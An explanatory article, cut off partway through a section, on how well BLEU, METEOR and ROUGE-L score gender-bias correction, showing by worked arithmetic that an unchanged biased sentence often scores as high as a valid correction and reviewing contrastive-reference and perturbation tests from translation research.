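# Scoring debiased text with BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE, compared with human ratings of coherence and remaining bias

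## Bias correction and the metrics used to score it

Bias correction means rewriting a biased sentence to remove the bias while keeping the rest of its meaning, as when "fireman" becomes "firefighter". Researchers have set language models this task in several languages. *CORGI-PM* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) presents a Chinese corpus of gender-biased sentences with human corrections. *PolEval 2025 Task 2* (Wróblewska) describes a contest in gender-inclusive proofreading of Polish, and the Wiki Neutrality Corpus collects edits that removed slanted phrasing from Wikipedia. To score a system, researchers often measure how much of the wording of a human rewrite of the same sentence appears in the system's output, usually with BLEU, METEOR or ROUGE. Researchers devised these metrics for translation and summarisation, and it isn't obvious that a high score means the bias is gone.

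*Overview of the NLPCC 2025 Shared Task* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats bias correction as sentence correction, in which a model must turn a biased sentence into a non-biased one. (A shared task is a contest in which several teams work on the same data.) *From Detection to Mitigation* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes an entry to that contest and adds the condition that the revision must preserve the original meaning.

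"Debiasing" can also refer to work on the model itself. In *IHLC at LT-EDI 2026*, Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan (2026) fed pairs of biased and inclusive sentences to Gemma-3-4B-it, a small Google language model, and recorded its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer of the network to the next. They calculated the difference in activations for each pair, then used principal component analysis to find the main direction of variation across those differences. While the model writes, their code adds a multiple of that direction to the activations at layer 16, which pushes the wording towards inclusiveness without retraining. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026) applies the same general idea to neurons. Such methods may well produce corrected sentences, in which case they are a form of bias correction. An evaluator still has to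 check the sentences, since a change in the activations doesn't prove that any particular sentence is free of bias.

The survey *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models* (2023) classifies gender swapping as a way to prepare training data. In counterfactual data augmentation, developers replace the binary gender words in a training sentence with their opposites and train on the new sentence, either alone or together with the original. A variant flips gendered text with probability 0.5 instead of duplicating everything. Swapping can balance a corpus, but it rarely corrects a biased sentence. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese sentence that means "But you are still a woman, even if you are strong." The swapped version tells a man that he is still a man even if he is strong, which makes little sense. Their annotators wrote instead that even the strongest have moments of vulnerability.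 In another example, swapping turns a remark that a team consists entirely of male science students into one about an all-female team, while the human correction just says that they are all science students.

### How annotators correct a sentence

CORGI-PM contains 32.9 thousand sentences, of which 5.2 thousand are biased and come with a human correction. Six native Chinese speakers, three women and three men, wrote the corrections after reading research on gender bias. They were asked to remove the bias, keep the original meaning and vary the wording where they could. Zhang and colleagues sort the corrections into three main patterns.

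The first replaces a gendered pronoun or noun with a neutral one. For example, "The cleaning woman praised while sweeping the floor" becomes, in translation, "The cleaners praised while sweeping the floor," with only the noun changed.

The second pattern replaces a gendered adjective with a neutral description of similar meaning. One sentence praises a man called Li as "tall and handsome", and the correction changes "handsome" to "good-looking". The same correction changes "young male" to "young people", so annotators do combine the patterns.

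When the bias lies in what a sentence claims, neither kind of replacement works, so the annotators add a comment. For example, they appended "The world should belong to people, not to men and women" to the line "I want the world, and the world then belonged to the men." In the Chinese, the human correction leaves the original sentence unchanged, so anyone who scores a system by its word overlap with that correction will count every word of the biased sentence as correct.

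The annotators also deleted gendered pronouns and changed metaphors, for example removing the maiden from a description of dunes "as serene as a maiden". Their corrections are generally longer than the originals, with the average in the test set rising from 85.2 characters to 89.9. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to the comments and partly to the extra conjunctions and longer descriptions that an annotator needs to keep a sentence coherent. Annotators were also told to vary their wording, and a biased sentence has many acceptable corrections, so another annotator would have written a different one.

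### Sources, references and tokens

The source is the original biased sentence given to the system, and the reference is the debiased version written by a human. An overlap metric compares the system's output with the reference. It compares tokens, which are the units a program splits text into, and n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. "The gold heels" has three 1-grams (unigrams), two 2-grams (bigrams) and one 3-gram.

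Tokenisation, or splitting text into units, is mostly trivial in English because spaces separate the words. Chinese has no such spaces, so one either runs a program that guesses the word boundaries or counts single characters. The corrected sentences in the CORGI-PM test set contain 30.0 thousand words or 46.9 thousand characters. The choice of unit can determine whether a biased word counts as an error at all. In one CORGI-PM sentence, the source has 女人 ("woman") and the reference has 人 ("person"). If the text is split into words, these are different tokens, so a system that leaves 女人 unchanged has a mismatch. If it is split into characters, the 人 in 女人 matches the reference and only 女 is surplus.

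### BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L

One pair of sentences can show how all three formulas work. Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, use the output "the president spoke to the audience" and the reference "the president then spoke to the audience". The output lacks the word "then" and is otherwise identical to the reference.

Researchers at IBM published BLEU in 2002 for the evaluation of machine translation. For each n from 1 to 4, one counts the n-grams of the output that also occur in the reference and divides by the number of n-grams in the output. This gives the precision pₙ. The count has a ceiling ("clipping"): a word that occurs twice in the reference can match at most twice, so that an output can't pile up matches by repeating "the". The score is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

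BLEU = BP · (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

If the output has c tokens and the reference has r, then BP is 1 when c is at least r and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise. Without this penalty, a system could get high precision by writing very little. Wu and colleagues give the equivalent form BP · exp(Σ wₙ log pₙ), with a weight wₙ for each n-gram length. In the example, all 6 unigrams match, as do 4 of 5 bigrams, 2 of 4 trigrams and 1 of 3 four-grams. The geometric mean is 0.60, the penalty for 6 tokens against 7 is 0.85, and BLEU is 0.51. One missing word lowers the score by about half because every longer n-gram that spans the gap fails to match.

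Banerjee and Lavie built METEOR to fix what they saw as BLEU's weaknesses in judging translations. BLEU has no direct measure of recall, the share of the reference that the output covers. It also uses a geometric mean of n-gram precisions, which is zero if any of them is zero. This makes BLEU scores for single sentences close to meaningless, and its designers meant it for counts over a whole test set.

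METEOR begins by pairing off the words of output and reference, each word with at most one partner. It does so in stages: first identical words, then words with the same stem, then synonyms according to WordNet, an English dictionary database that groups words by meaning. From the number of pairs come a precision P (pairs divided by the length of the output) and a recall R (pairs divided by the length of the reference). A weighted harmonic mean then combines them, with most of the weight on recall:

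F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

A penalty covers word order. One groups the paired words into the fewest possible chunks, where a chunk is a stretch that runs in the same order and without gaps in both sentences:

Penalty = 0.5 · (chunks / pairs)³

METEOR = F · (1 − Penalty)

The example has two chunks, "the president" and "spoke to the audience", and six pairs. P is 1, R is 6/7, F is 0.87, the penalty is just under 0.02 and the score is 0.85.

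The constants in these formulas are adjustable and have changed between versions. Lavie and Agarwal (2007), in *Meteor*, write the mean as PR / (αP + (1 − α)R) and the penalty as γ · (chunks / pairs)^β. The original version used α = 0.9, β = 3 and γ = 0.5. They retuned these values to 0.81, 0.83 and 0.28 to agree better with human judgments of English translations, which lowers the score for the same pair of sentences from 0.85 to 0.78. They had no free synonym dictionary for Spanish, French or German, so in those languages METEOR matched only identical words and stems. A METEOR score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version and language resources were used.

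ROUGE is a family of metrics that Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004 for the evaluation of automatic summaries. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the reference has m tokens and the output n, then

R = LCS / m, P = LCS / n, F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

More general versions put a weight β on recall, and F1 is the case β = 1. In the example, the LCS is the whole six-token output, so R is 6/7, P is 1 and F1 is 0.92. The same small error therefore scores 0.51, 0.85 or 0.92 depending on the metric, so comparing a BLEU score with a ROUGE score makes no sense.

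BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE compare the output with a reference and, in the standard set-up, don't use the source, which is a serious gap for bias correction. Suppose the reference for the CORGI-PM sentence about a woman in gold heels begins "the person who could handle the gold heels". One system leaves the source unchanged and writes "the woman who", while another writes "the one who". Each output differs from the reference only in that one word, so both lose the same n-grams and get the same BLEU and ROUGE-L scores. They also get the same METEOR score, unless its dictionary lists one of the two words as a synonym of "person". But the first output is still biased, while the second is a valid alternative to the reference, and none of the formulas includes information about which word had to go. Synonym matching could even make this worse, because METEOR could count an uncorrected "fireman" as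 a match if its dictionary listed it as a synonym of "firefighter".

The evidence in favour of these metrics also concerns a different question, the quality of translations. Banerjee and Lavie compared scores with human ratings of Chinese-to-English translation. The correlation was high across whole systems (0.964 for METEOR and 0.817 for BLEU), but for METEOR on single sentences it fell to 0.331. The judges rated adequacy (how much of the meaning comes across) and fluency, but not bias, which a translator has no reason to remove.

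### What human raters judge

Human raters judge bias correction on three criteria, though few studies collect ratings for all of them. Coherence is how fluent and well connected the output is, whether or not it is biased. Residual bias is the bias that remains after correction. Meaning preservation is how much of the source's content, apart from the bias, the output keeps.

Zhang and colleagues collected human ratings of coherence and remaining bias. They shuffled corrections by people and by models and asked annotators, who weren't told which was which, to grade them from 1 to 7. A 7 means "extremely fluent" on the coherence scale and "extremely gender biased" on the bias scale, so a good correction scores high on coherence and low on bias. There was no separate scale for meaning preservation. The LT-EDI 2026 contest, which Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan entered, gives one score for the removal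 of gender assumptions, one for neutral wording and one for "quality and relevance", which covers both fluency and meaning. A low mark on that last score could therefore come from either clumsy grammar or a changed message.

Meaning preservation is the hardest of the three to define. Under the guidelines in *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models*, it is a yes-or-no judgment of whether the core meaning survives, and changes in detail are largely allowed. In their example, the original sentence describes a seminar that inspired a woman and gave her confidence. "She felt motivated after the woman-to-woman seminar" passes, although the two sentences share only "she", "the" and "seminar". An overlap metric would give this pair a score near the bottom of its range.

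When the bias is the whole point of a sentence, such as "Girls are bad at science", it is even harder to decide what the output should preserve. Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan's steered model produced the reply that people of all gender identities "can excel in STEM fields", which they class as a failure of faithfulness because it departs from the original sentence. This was the most common problem in their hand analysis, affecting 25 of 47 outputs. (The outputs come from the half of the contest that asked for replies to biased statements, but the two analysed them much as one would analyse rewrites.) Another 5 had residual bias. For example, "Boys are careless" became "People of all gender identities lack awareness and responsibility", which extends the insult from boys to everyone. A rater who looks only for unequal treatment of the sexes might miss this, but Rajeev P and Jagadeeshan counted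 it as bias. In 2 outputs, several words were run together into one. An output can thus fail on faithfulness, residual bias or coherence while doing well on the other two, and a single overlap score cannot distinguish these cases.

Researchers still use overlap scores for practical reasons. Banerjee and Lavie call automatic evaluation "much faster, easier and cheaper" than human evaluation, and a developer can run it after every change to a system. If the tokenisation and settings are fixed, the same outputs always get the same score, which a panel of raters cannot guarantee, and results from different papers on the same test set can be compared. Raters for bias are also expensive. The CORGI-PM annotators all had a degree and had to study the research literature before they could start. Banerjee and Lavie concede that no single number can capture every aspect of translation quality, and some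 recent work on bias uses overlap as one of several measures. *UnBias-Plus* (2026), a toolkit that detects, explains and rewrites biased text, reports ROUGE-L alongside a separate rating of rewrite quality from 1 to 5.

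## What copying the biased sentence scores, by arithmetic

A system that returns every sentence unchanged removes no bias, so it should score near the bottom on any useful measure of bias correction. Its score is the unchanged-input baseline. In translation this baseline is usually close to zero, because a Chinese sentence, for example, shares almost no words with its English reference. In bias correction the source and the reference are in the same language, and the reference often repeats most of the source.

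Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) give an example from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus in *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*. The source sentence is "The lyrics are about mankind's perceived idea of hell." The Wikipedia editor changed only "mankind", to "humanity". If "'s" and the full stop count as separate tokens, each version has 11 tokens.

Suppose a system copies the source. Of its 11 unigrams, 10 match the reference. "Mankind" also belongs to two bigrams, three trigrams and four 4-grams, and none of these match, which leaves 8 of 10, 6 of 9 and 4 of 8. The two sentences are equally long, so there is no brevity penalty:

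BLEU = (10/11 · 8/10 · 6/9 · 4/8)^(1/4) = 0.70

The longest common subsequence has 10 tokens, so recall, precision and ROUGE-L are all 10/11, or 0.91.

Suppose another system replaces "mankind" with "people", which is a valid alternative. As in the gold heels example, the same n-grams fail to match, so BLEU is again 0.70 and ROUGE-L is again 0.91.

A third system rewrites more freely: "The lyrics are about how people imagine hell." Six of its 9 tokens match the reference ("the", "lyrics", "are", "about", "hell" and the full stop), as do 4 of 8 bigrams, 2 of 7 trigrams and 1 of 6 four-grams. The geometric mean of these precisions is 0.35 and the brevity penalty exp(1 − 11/9) is 0.80, so BLEU is 0.28. ROUGE-L is 0.60. The biased copy scores much higher than this unbiased sentence on both metrics.

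Subtracting the copying baseline from each score doesn't help, because the output with "people" would then get zero and the free rewrite would get a negative score.

In *BLEU*, Papineni, Roukos and colleagues scored a human translator, a native English speaker, at 0.26 against two reference translations. The best of the three commercial systems they tested scored 0.09. A score of 0.70 would have been extraordinary for translation, the task they designed BLEU for, but a debiasing system can get it by copying the biased sentence unchanged.

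### METEOR and the synonyms of "mankind"

METEOR can score the copy, which has "mankind", higher than the output with "people", which is the wrong order. Without synonym matching, both score 0.91 under the original formula. Each has 10 words that match the reference, in two chunks, so precision and recall are both 10/11 and the penalty is 0.5 · (2/10)³ = 0.004.

With synonym matching, the result depends on WordNet, which lists "mankind" and "humanity" as synonyms. Open English Wordnet (2024), a maintained successor to the original database, has them in one set with "humankind", "humans" and "man", defined as all the living human inhabitants of the earth. One of the set's usage examples includes an objection to "mankind": "she always used 'humankind' because 'mankind' seemed to slight the women". "People" isn't in the set, and HyperDic, an online dictionary with the same entry, lists it as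 a member of the group these words name, not as a synonym.

All 11 words of the biased copy therefore match the reference in a single chunk, and its METEOR score rises to 0.9996. A system that reproduced the human reference word for word would get the same score. The output with "people" stays at 0.91.

| Output | BLEU | ROUGE-L | METEOR without synonyms | METEOR with synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
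| Source unchanged ("mankind") | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| "People" in place of "mankind" | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| "The lyrics are about how people imagine hell." | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Identical to the reference ("humanity") | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

These figures assume that a synonym scores as much as an identical word. Krishna's *Source code for nltk.translate.meteor_score* shows that METEOR works this way in NLTK, a free Python toolkit for language processing. The program also accepts any dictionary sense of a word, whatever the context, so a leftover "man" that refers to one particular man would still match "humanity".

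A later version of METEOR gives synonyms less credit. *Meteor Universal* (Denkowski and Lavie, 2014) weights an English synonym match at 0.80 and an exact match at 1, and it weights content words more than function words such as "the". If the content words are "lyrics", "mankind", "perceived", "idea" and "hell", the formula gives 0.61 for the biased copy and 0.48 for the output with "people". (The reference itself gets only 0.63, because the penalty for word order is much harsher in this version and, in the published formula, never quite reaches zero.) This version also counts matches from a table of paraphrases, at 0.60 each. Even if that table pairs "people" with "humanity", the unbiased output only reaches 0.59. The lower credit for synonyms narrows the gap between the two outputs, but the biased one still scores higher.

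This problem is mostly confined to English. According to the manual, Denkowski's *Meteor 1.5*, only English has synonym matching, and for unsupported languages, such as Chinese, the program counts only exact matches.

### The general case of one changed word

The same reasoning works for a sentence of any length. A sentence of n tokens contains n − k + 1 runs of k tokens. If the biased word has at least three tokens on each side, it belongs to k of those runs, for every k from 1 to 4. A copy of the source loses exactly these, so that

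p_k = (n − 2k + 1) / (n − k + 1)

The formula also holds when the editor deletes the biased word without replacing it. The copy then has one extra word, which keeps the same number of n-grams from matching, and it incurs no brevity penalty because it is longer than the reference.

In the part of the Wiki Neutrality Corpus where the editor changed or deleted a single word, sentences average 26.22 tokens. With n = 26, the four precisions are 25/26, 23/25, 21/24 and 19/23, and BLEU is 0.89, or 89 on a scale of 0 to 100. This is close to the 91.33 that Pryzant and colleagues measured for unchanged source sentences from this part of the corpus.

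| Tokens in the sentence | BLEU of a copy | METEOR of a copy, without synonyms | ROUGE-L of a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| 20 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 26 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

For long sentences, p_k is roughly 1 − k/n. The average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so BLEU is roughly 1 − 2.5/n. ROUGE-L is exactly 1 − 1/n. The penalty for leaving the bias in therefore shrinks as the sentence gets longer, although a reader may find the biased word just as objectionable in a sentence of 50 words as in one of 11.

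The position of the changed word matters too. The first word of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length, so a copy loses less when that is the word that should have changed. In a sentence of 11 tokens, BLEU for the copy is 0.89 instead of 0.70. Many sentences with a generic "he" begin with it, and in those the score is least sensitive to whether the system changed the word.

The score also depends on tokenisation and sentence length. In the CORGI-PM sentence about the woman in gold heels, the annotator deleted one character of 22, 女. A copy of the source gets a BLEU of 0.87 if the tokens are characters and 0.78 if the sentence is divided into 14 words. The average biased sentence in the CORGI-PM test set is much longer, about 85 characters, and a copy of that length that differs from the reference by one character gets 0.97.

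### When the reference changes more

A copy scores much lower when the editor rewrites most of the sentence. In another pair from Pryzant and colleagues, the editor changed "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity." to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity." If capitals are ignored, a copy of the source matches 5 of 11 unigrams, 3 of 10 bigrams, 2 of 9 trigrams and 1 of 8 four-grams, for a BLEU of 0.25.

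The copied sentence still presumes the programmer is a man, but its low BLEU score mostly reflects differences in plurals and the choice between "usually" and "often". If a system makes the smallest possible correction and changes "his" to "their", BLEU rises only from 0.25 to 0.26. The change adds one matching unigram and nothing else, because the reference has "careers" where the output has "career".

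METEOR does better on this pair because it matches "programmer" with "programmers" and "career" with "careers" by stem. The original formula gives 0.77 for the copy and 0.89 for the version with "their". So an overlap metric can reward the removal of bias if the system picks the same neutral word as the annotator and the metric does not heavily penalize the other differences. The system is more likely to pick the same word here, where English has few alternatives to "their", than when replacing "mankind", which has several neutral substitutes.

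Papineni and colleagues argue for scoring whole test sets, which partly addresses this criticism. If translators with different styles wrote the references, a system that happens to miss the reference's wording in one sentence will happen to match it in another, and because this applies to all systems, the effect cancels out when they are compared. This is a reasonable defence against examples about unlucky word choices, but not against copying. A copy contains every word that the annotator kept, in every sentence, so averaging over a thousand sentences leaves its advantage intact. A system that rewrites freely is at a disadvantage in every sentence for the same reason.

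*Text Editing by Command* (2020) raises the same problem for a system that edits a sentence according to a user's instructions. It defends BLEU on the ground that a good edit shouldn't stray far from the reference, but warns that a model which "simply parrots back the source sentence" could get an unduly high score. In its experiment, the unchanged source got a BLEU of 0.67, while a trained version of the editor that saw only the source sentence, without the instruction, got 0.62.

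### References that keep the biased sentence

Where a CORGI-PM annotator only added a comment, a copy of the source matches the reference throughout, so all four precisions are 1. The only thing that lowers BLEU is the brevity penalty. If the source has c tokens and the comment adds a, the reference has c + a, and

BLEU = exp(1 − (c + a)/c) = exp(−a/c)

In Zhang and colleagues' line about the world that belonged to the men, the source is 我想要世界,而世界当时属于男人们。, which has 17 characters including punctuation. The reference adds a 15-character comment, which brings it to 32. A copy of the source gets a BLEU score of exp(−15/17), or 0.41. Its ROUGE-L is 0.69, from a precision of 1 and a recall of 17/32.

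The copy scores only 0.41 because it is short, not because it leaves the bias in. If a system wrote only the comment and left out the original sentence, its output would be unbiased but would fail to preserve the meaning. Its precisions would also be 1, but it would be two characters shorter than the copy and its BLEU would be 0.32, so the biased half of the reference scores higher than the unbiased half.

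The order reverses when the comment is longer. Zhang and colleagues also give the example of a sentence about the unsophisticated home front behind every man who chases a dream. It has 25 characters, and the annotator added about 37 to say that this sentiment entrenches the division of labour at home and should be despised. A copy of the source scores about 0.23, and the comment alone scores about 0.51. In both examples, the scores are unrelated to which half is biased.

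A system could also raise its BLEU score by padding the copy. If it adds 15 characters that match nothing in the reference, whether nonsense or a second sexist remark, the 17-character sentence becomes as long as the reference and the brevity penalty disappears. The precisions fall to 17/32, 16/31, 15/30 and 14/29, which gives a BLEU of 0.51, compared with 0.41 for the plain copy.

Over a whole test set, even the penalty for shortness is small. Papineni and colleagues compute the brevity penalty once, from the total lengths of the outputs and references. Corrections in the CORGI-PM test set are only slightly longer than their sources on average, so a system that copied every source would have a brevity penalty of exp(1 − 89.9/85.2), or about 0.95. The sentences with long comments would add to its total of matching n-grams, while their missing characters would lower its score very little.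 The rest of its score would depend on how much the annotators changed in the other sentences, which we can't work out from average lengths.

### Would more references help?

One could reply that a single reference is too few. If several people correct each sentence, a system is more likely to match wording that one of them used.

The metrics combine multiple references differently. BLEU counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any reference, and counts repeats only up to the number in the reference that contains that n-gram most often. Its brevity penalty uses the reference closest in length to the output. METEOR, as Banerjee and Lavie designed it, scores the output against each reference separately and keeps the best score. Lin's *ROUGE* also takes the maximum, but the original ROUGE program adds a step that leaves out each reference in turn and averages the results.

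Adding a second reference helps, but only with the wording that reference includes. If the sentence about hell has a second reference with "people" instead of "humanity", the output with "people" gets a BLEU of 1.00, while the biased copy stays at 0.70. A system that chose "everyone's perceived idea of hell" would still get 0.70, the same as the copy.

The result is less encouraging if the annotators rewrite freely. Suppose one reference is "The lyrics are about how people imagine hell" and the other is "The theme is humanity's perceived idea of hell." The biased copy gets a BLEU of 0.28 against the first and 0.48 against the second. When BLEU uses both, the copy matches "the lyrics are about" in the first and "'s perceived idea of hell" in the second, and its score rises to 0.70. The output that only replaces "mankind" with "people" gets 0.72. ROUGE-L compares the copy with each reference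 separately and keeps the higher score, 0.67.

As long as no reference contains "mankind", the n-grams around it can't match, and a copy can't score above the value given by the formula for one changed word. This limit disappears once a reference keeps the biased wording. Suppose a second annotator neutralises the Chinese sentence about the world that belonged to the men in exactly 17 characters. A copy of the source finds all its n-grams in the reference with the comment, and the new reference is the closest to it in length, so there is no brevity penalty. Adding an unbiased reference has therefore raised the biased sentence's BLEU score from 0.41 to 1.00.

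Measurements from related tasks support this. Papineni and colleagues warn that scores rise with the number of references. The human translator who got 0.26 against two references got 0.35 against four. In *Polly Want a Cracker*, Mao and Lee (2019) tested copying on paraphrase generation, in which a system must say the same thing in different words. They scored the unchanged input against all available references and compared the result with the best published systems. On pairs of tweets, the copy got a BLEU of 65.26, compared with 45.74 for the best system, and a METEOR of 41.73, compared with 20.18. On questions from Quora, the copy scored higher on METEOR but slightly lower on BLEU, with 41.59 compared with 43.54. The copy's scores generally rose with the number of references up to a point, after which Mao and Lee saw no clear trend.

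They also found that copying failed on a data set of image captions, in which different people describe the same picture. The copy's BLEU was 19.0, against 44.0 for the best system. Different captions of one picture often mention different things, so an input shares few words with its references. Copying therefore scores well only when the references stay close to the source. In bias correction they often do, because annotators are supposed to keep everything except the bias.

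One could ask annotators for references that differ as much as possible from the source. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) tried this for translation in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*. They asked linguists to paraphrase existing German references "as much as possible", then checked how well the BLEU ranking of 22 translation systems agreed with a human ranking. The rank correlation was 0.91 with the paraphrased official reference and 0.88 with the official reference itself. Using all four of their references together gave 0.90, so the kind of reference mattered more than the number. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (2020) similarly found only slight gains from extra references, even when two native speakers wrote five paraphrases for each of 500 sentences.

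These small improvements were measured on translations of differing quality, and none of the raters was looking for bias. A heavily paraphrased reference does lower the score of a biased copy. In the example, the reference about how people imagine hell lowers it from 0.70 to 0.28. But the output with "people" also falls, to 0.29, so the metric still barely distinguishes the two. More references would help most if annotators wrote minimal corrections that covered the plausible neutral words and never kept the biased one. Those references would amount to a list of acceptable and unacceptable words for each sentence, and checking the output directly against such a list would be simpler.

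### How often do systems copy?

This arithmetic gives the score of a copied sentence. It doesn't show how often real systems leave a sentence unchanged, because a score isn't enough to calculate the number of copies.

Suppose every sentence in a test set has 26 tokens, with one biased word in the middle that the annotator replaced with a neutral word. A system that copies every sentence unchanged gets a BLEU of 0.89. A system that replaces every biased word with a different neutral word from the annotator's also gets 0.89. A system that copies half the sentences and reproduces the reference for the other half gets 0.95, so it would rank above the system that removed the bias from every sentence.

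The share of sentences a system copies unchanged can vary widely with its training method. *Rewrite to Translate, Translate to Reward* (2026) reports this share for systems that rewrite sentences to make them easier for a program to translate. Systems trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example rewrites, left 75–90% of the sentences unchanged. A system trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded rewrites that led to better translations, left 9.47% unchanged, even though its rewrites stayed very close to the source, with a median character similarity of 0.90. These percentages don't apply to bias correction, because the task is different and some of the sentences may not have needed rewriting. But an evaluator can measure this share for any bias correction system by comparing each output with its source, which takes a few lines of code and no human raters.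 A low share wouldn't prove that the bias is gone, since a system can change the punctuation and keep "mankind".

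## Tests that change only the gendered words

Most outputs differ from their source in several places, so a change in BLEU can have several causes. To isolate the effect of gendered words, testers change only those words in a sentence and record how much the metric's score changes. Translation researchers have run most of these tests, because many languages force a translator to choose a gender that English leaves open. For example, "a good teacher" is "un bon enseignant" in French if the teacher is a man and "une bonne enseignante" if she is a woman. The right answer in such a test is usually a masculine or feminine form rather than a neutral one, so the tests measure only whether a metric responds to the kind of word that bias correction has to change, not bias correction itself.

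### Two references that differ only in gender

*Gender in Danger?* (Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues, 2020) presents MuST-SHE, a test set of English speech from TED talks with written translations into Italian and French. It has 1,062 segments for Italian and 1,074 for French, each with at least one neutral English word that needs a masculine or feminine translation. For every correct reference, a linguist wrote a "wrong" one that changes only the gendered words, giving them all the opposite gender. When a woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", the correct Italian reference is "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai" and the wrong one is "Sono nato e cresciuto a Mumbai". Even experts can easily miss gendered words. When a second linguist independently wrote the wrong references, the two versions differed in about 11% of cases, always through an oversight.

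The evaluator scores the same outputs against both sets of references and subtracts one BLEU score from the other. A clumsy phrase or a missing clause lowers both scores by about the same amount, so the difference mostly depends on gender. Bentivogli and colleagues object to earlier studies that took a rise in ordinary BLEU as evidence of better gender translation, since BLEU can rise for many other reasons. They also counted how many of the references' gendered words each system got right and how many it put in the opposite gender.

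The comparison covered three systems. "End2End" translates the audio directly, "Cascade" transcribes the speech and then translates the text, and "Cascade+Tag" does the same but also receives the speaker's gender as a label.

| System | BLEU, correct references | BLEU, wrong references | Difference | Gendered words correct | Gendered words in opposite gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian, End2End | 21.5 | 19.7 | 1.8 | 43.3% | 16.4% |
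| Italian, Cascade | 24.1 | 22.4 | 1.8 | 41.1% | 17.5% |
| Italian, Cascade+Tag | 23.8 | 20.9 | 2.9 | 48.0% | 10.4% |
| French, End2End | 27.9 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 46.0% | 19.0% |
| French, Cascade | 32.2 | 30.1 | 2.1 | 49.6% | 20.5% |
| French, Cascade+Tag | 32.2 | 28.6 | 3.6 | 57.2% | 11.3% |

In French, the label nearly halved the share of words in the wrong gender, but both cascades had the same ordinary BLEU, 32.2. The effect was larger for women talking about themselves. In Italian, the label raised the share of their gendered words translated correctly from 15.9% to 43.0% and cut the share put in the masculine from 34.5% to 10.4%, while BLEU for the whole test set fell slightly, from 24.1 to 23.8.

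Reversing every gendered word in the references lowers a system's BLEU score by at most 3.6 points, whereas the shares of correct and opposite forms differ by 23.6 to 45.9 percentage points. Bentivogli and colleagues attribute the small drop in BLEU to the small number of gendered words, about 2,000 of the 30,000 total. Systems also often produce neither form. The French Cascade+Tag system did so for 31.5% of the gendered words, and in those cases the choice of reference doesn't affect the score.

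The same subtraction can be tried on bias correction, with the biased source as the wrong reference. For the sentence about mankind's perceived idea of hell, a copy of the source has a BLEU of 0.70 against the human reference and 1.00 against the source, a difference of −0.30. The output with "people" has 0.70 against both, and the free rewrite about how people imagine hell has 0.28 against both, so the difference is zero for each. A system that reproduces the human reference gets +0.30. Unlike ordinary BLEU, the difference ranks the copy last.

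This is a real improvement, but a difference of zero only means that the output has neither the source's word nor the reference's. "The lyrics are about men's perceived idea of hell" would also get zero. The method also needs a reference that differs from the source in nothing but the bias. In the sentence about the lead programmer, the editor changed several other words too, and a system that only corrects "his" to "their" gets 0.26 against the reference and 0.70 against the source. Its difference is −0.44, worse than that of the biased copy about hell. (A copy of the programmer sentence gets −0.75, so the order within that sentence is still right.)

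### One wrong pronoun in the output

The test can also hold the reference fixed and change the output. For *DEMETR*, Karpinska, Raj and colleagues (2022) took 100 sentences from each of ten languages, had commercial systems translate them into English and corrected the serious mistakes. They then made damaged copies of each translation, with exactly one error per copy and 35 kinds of change in all. For the gender error they replaced one pronoun, such as changing "He" to "She" in "He has been unable to relieve the pain with medication". A metric passes if it gives the undamaged translation the higher score, and a tie counts as a failure.

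Karpinska and colleagues count a wrong pronoun among ten types of critical error, which also include a wrong number, an added negation and a missing subject. Minor errors include misspellings and missing punctuation. The table gives the pass rate for some of the 14 metrics they tested. ROUGE-2 counts shared bigrams, and the last four metrics use neural networks.

| Metric | Critical errors | Minor errors |
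|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 80.3% | 72.5% |
| METEOR | 83.0% | 59.0% |
| ROUGE-2 | 76.9% | 47.1% |
| BERTScore | 98.1% | 98.5% |
| BLEURT-20 | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| COMET | 96.2% | 93.5% |
| COMET-QE | 84.5% | 89.9% |

These figures cover all ten critical errors, so the pass rate for pronouns alone may be higher or lower. BLEU still misses about a fifth of these errors, even though the two sentences being compared are otherwise identical. One likely reason is that the two sentences can get the same score. If the human reference has "the athlete" where the translation has "he", the pronoun doesn't match the reference, so changing it to "she" leaves the score the same.

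When BLEU registers the error, it counts it like any other mismatch. The full sentence continues "..., which the competition prohibits competitors from taking" and has 19 tokens. If the reference is the same sentence with "He", the output that begins with "She" has a BLEU of 0.94. If scoring is case-sensitive, an output that begins with "he" also gets 0.94, because it loses the same four n-grams. A reader would hardly notice the missing capital, but would be misled by "She" about who was in pain.

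### Why BLEU and gender accuracy can rise together

Kocmi, Limisiewicz and Stanovsky (2020), in *Gender Coreference and Bias Evaluation at WMT 2020*, report a result that seems to favour BLEU. They tested systems from WMT 2020, an annual translation contest, that translate English into Czech, German, Polish and Russian. Each sentence in their test, WinoMT, mentions two people by profession and uses a pronoun for one of them. In "The doctor asked the nurse to help her in the operation", "her" refers to the doctor, so the translation needs a feminine word for "doctor". A program finds that word in the translation and determines its gender. Across the systems, the share of correct genders correlated with BLEU at 0.66, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

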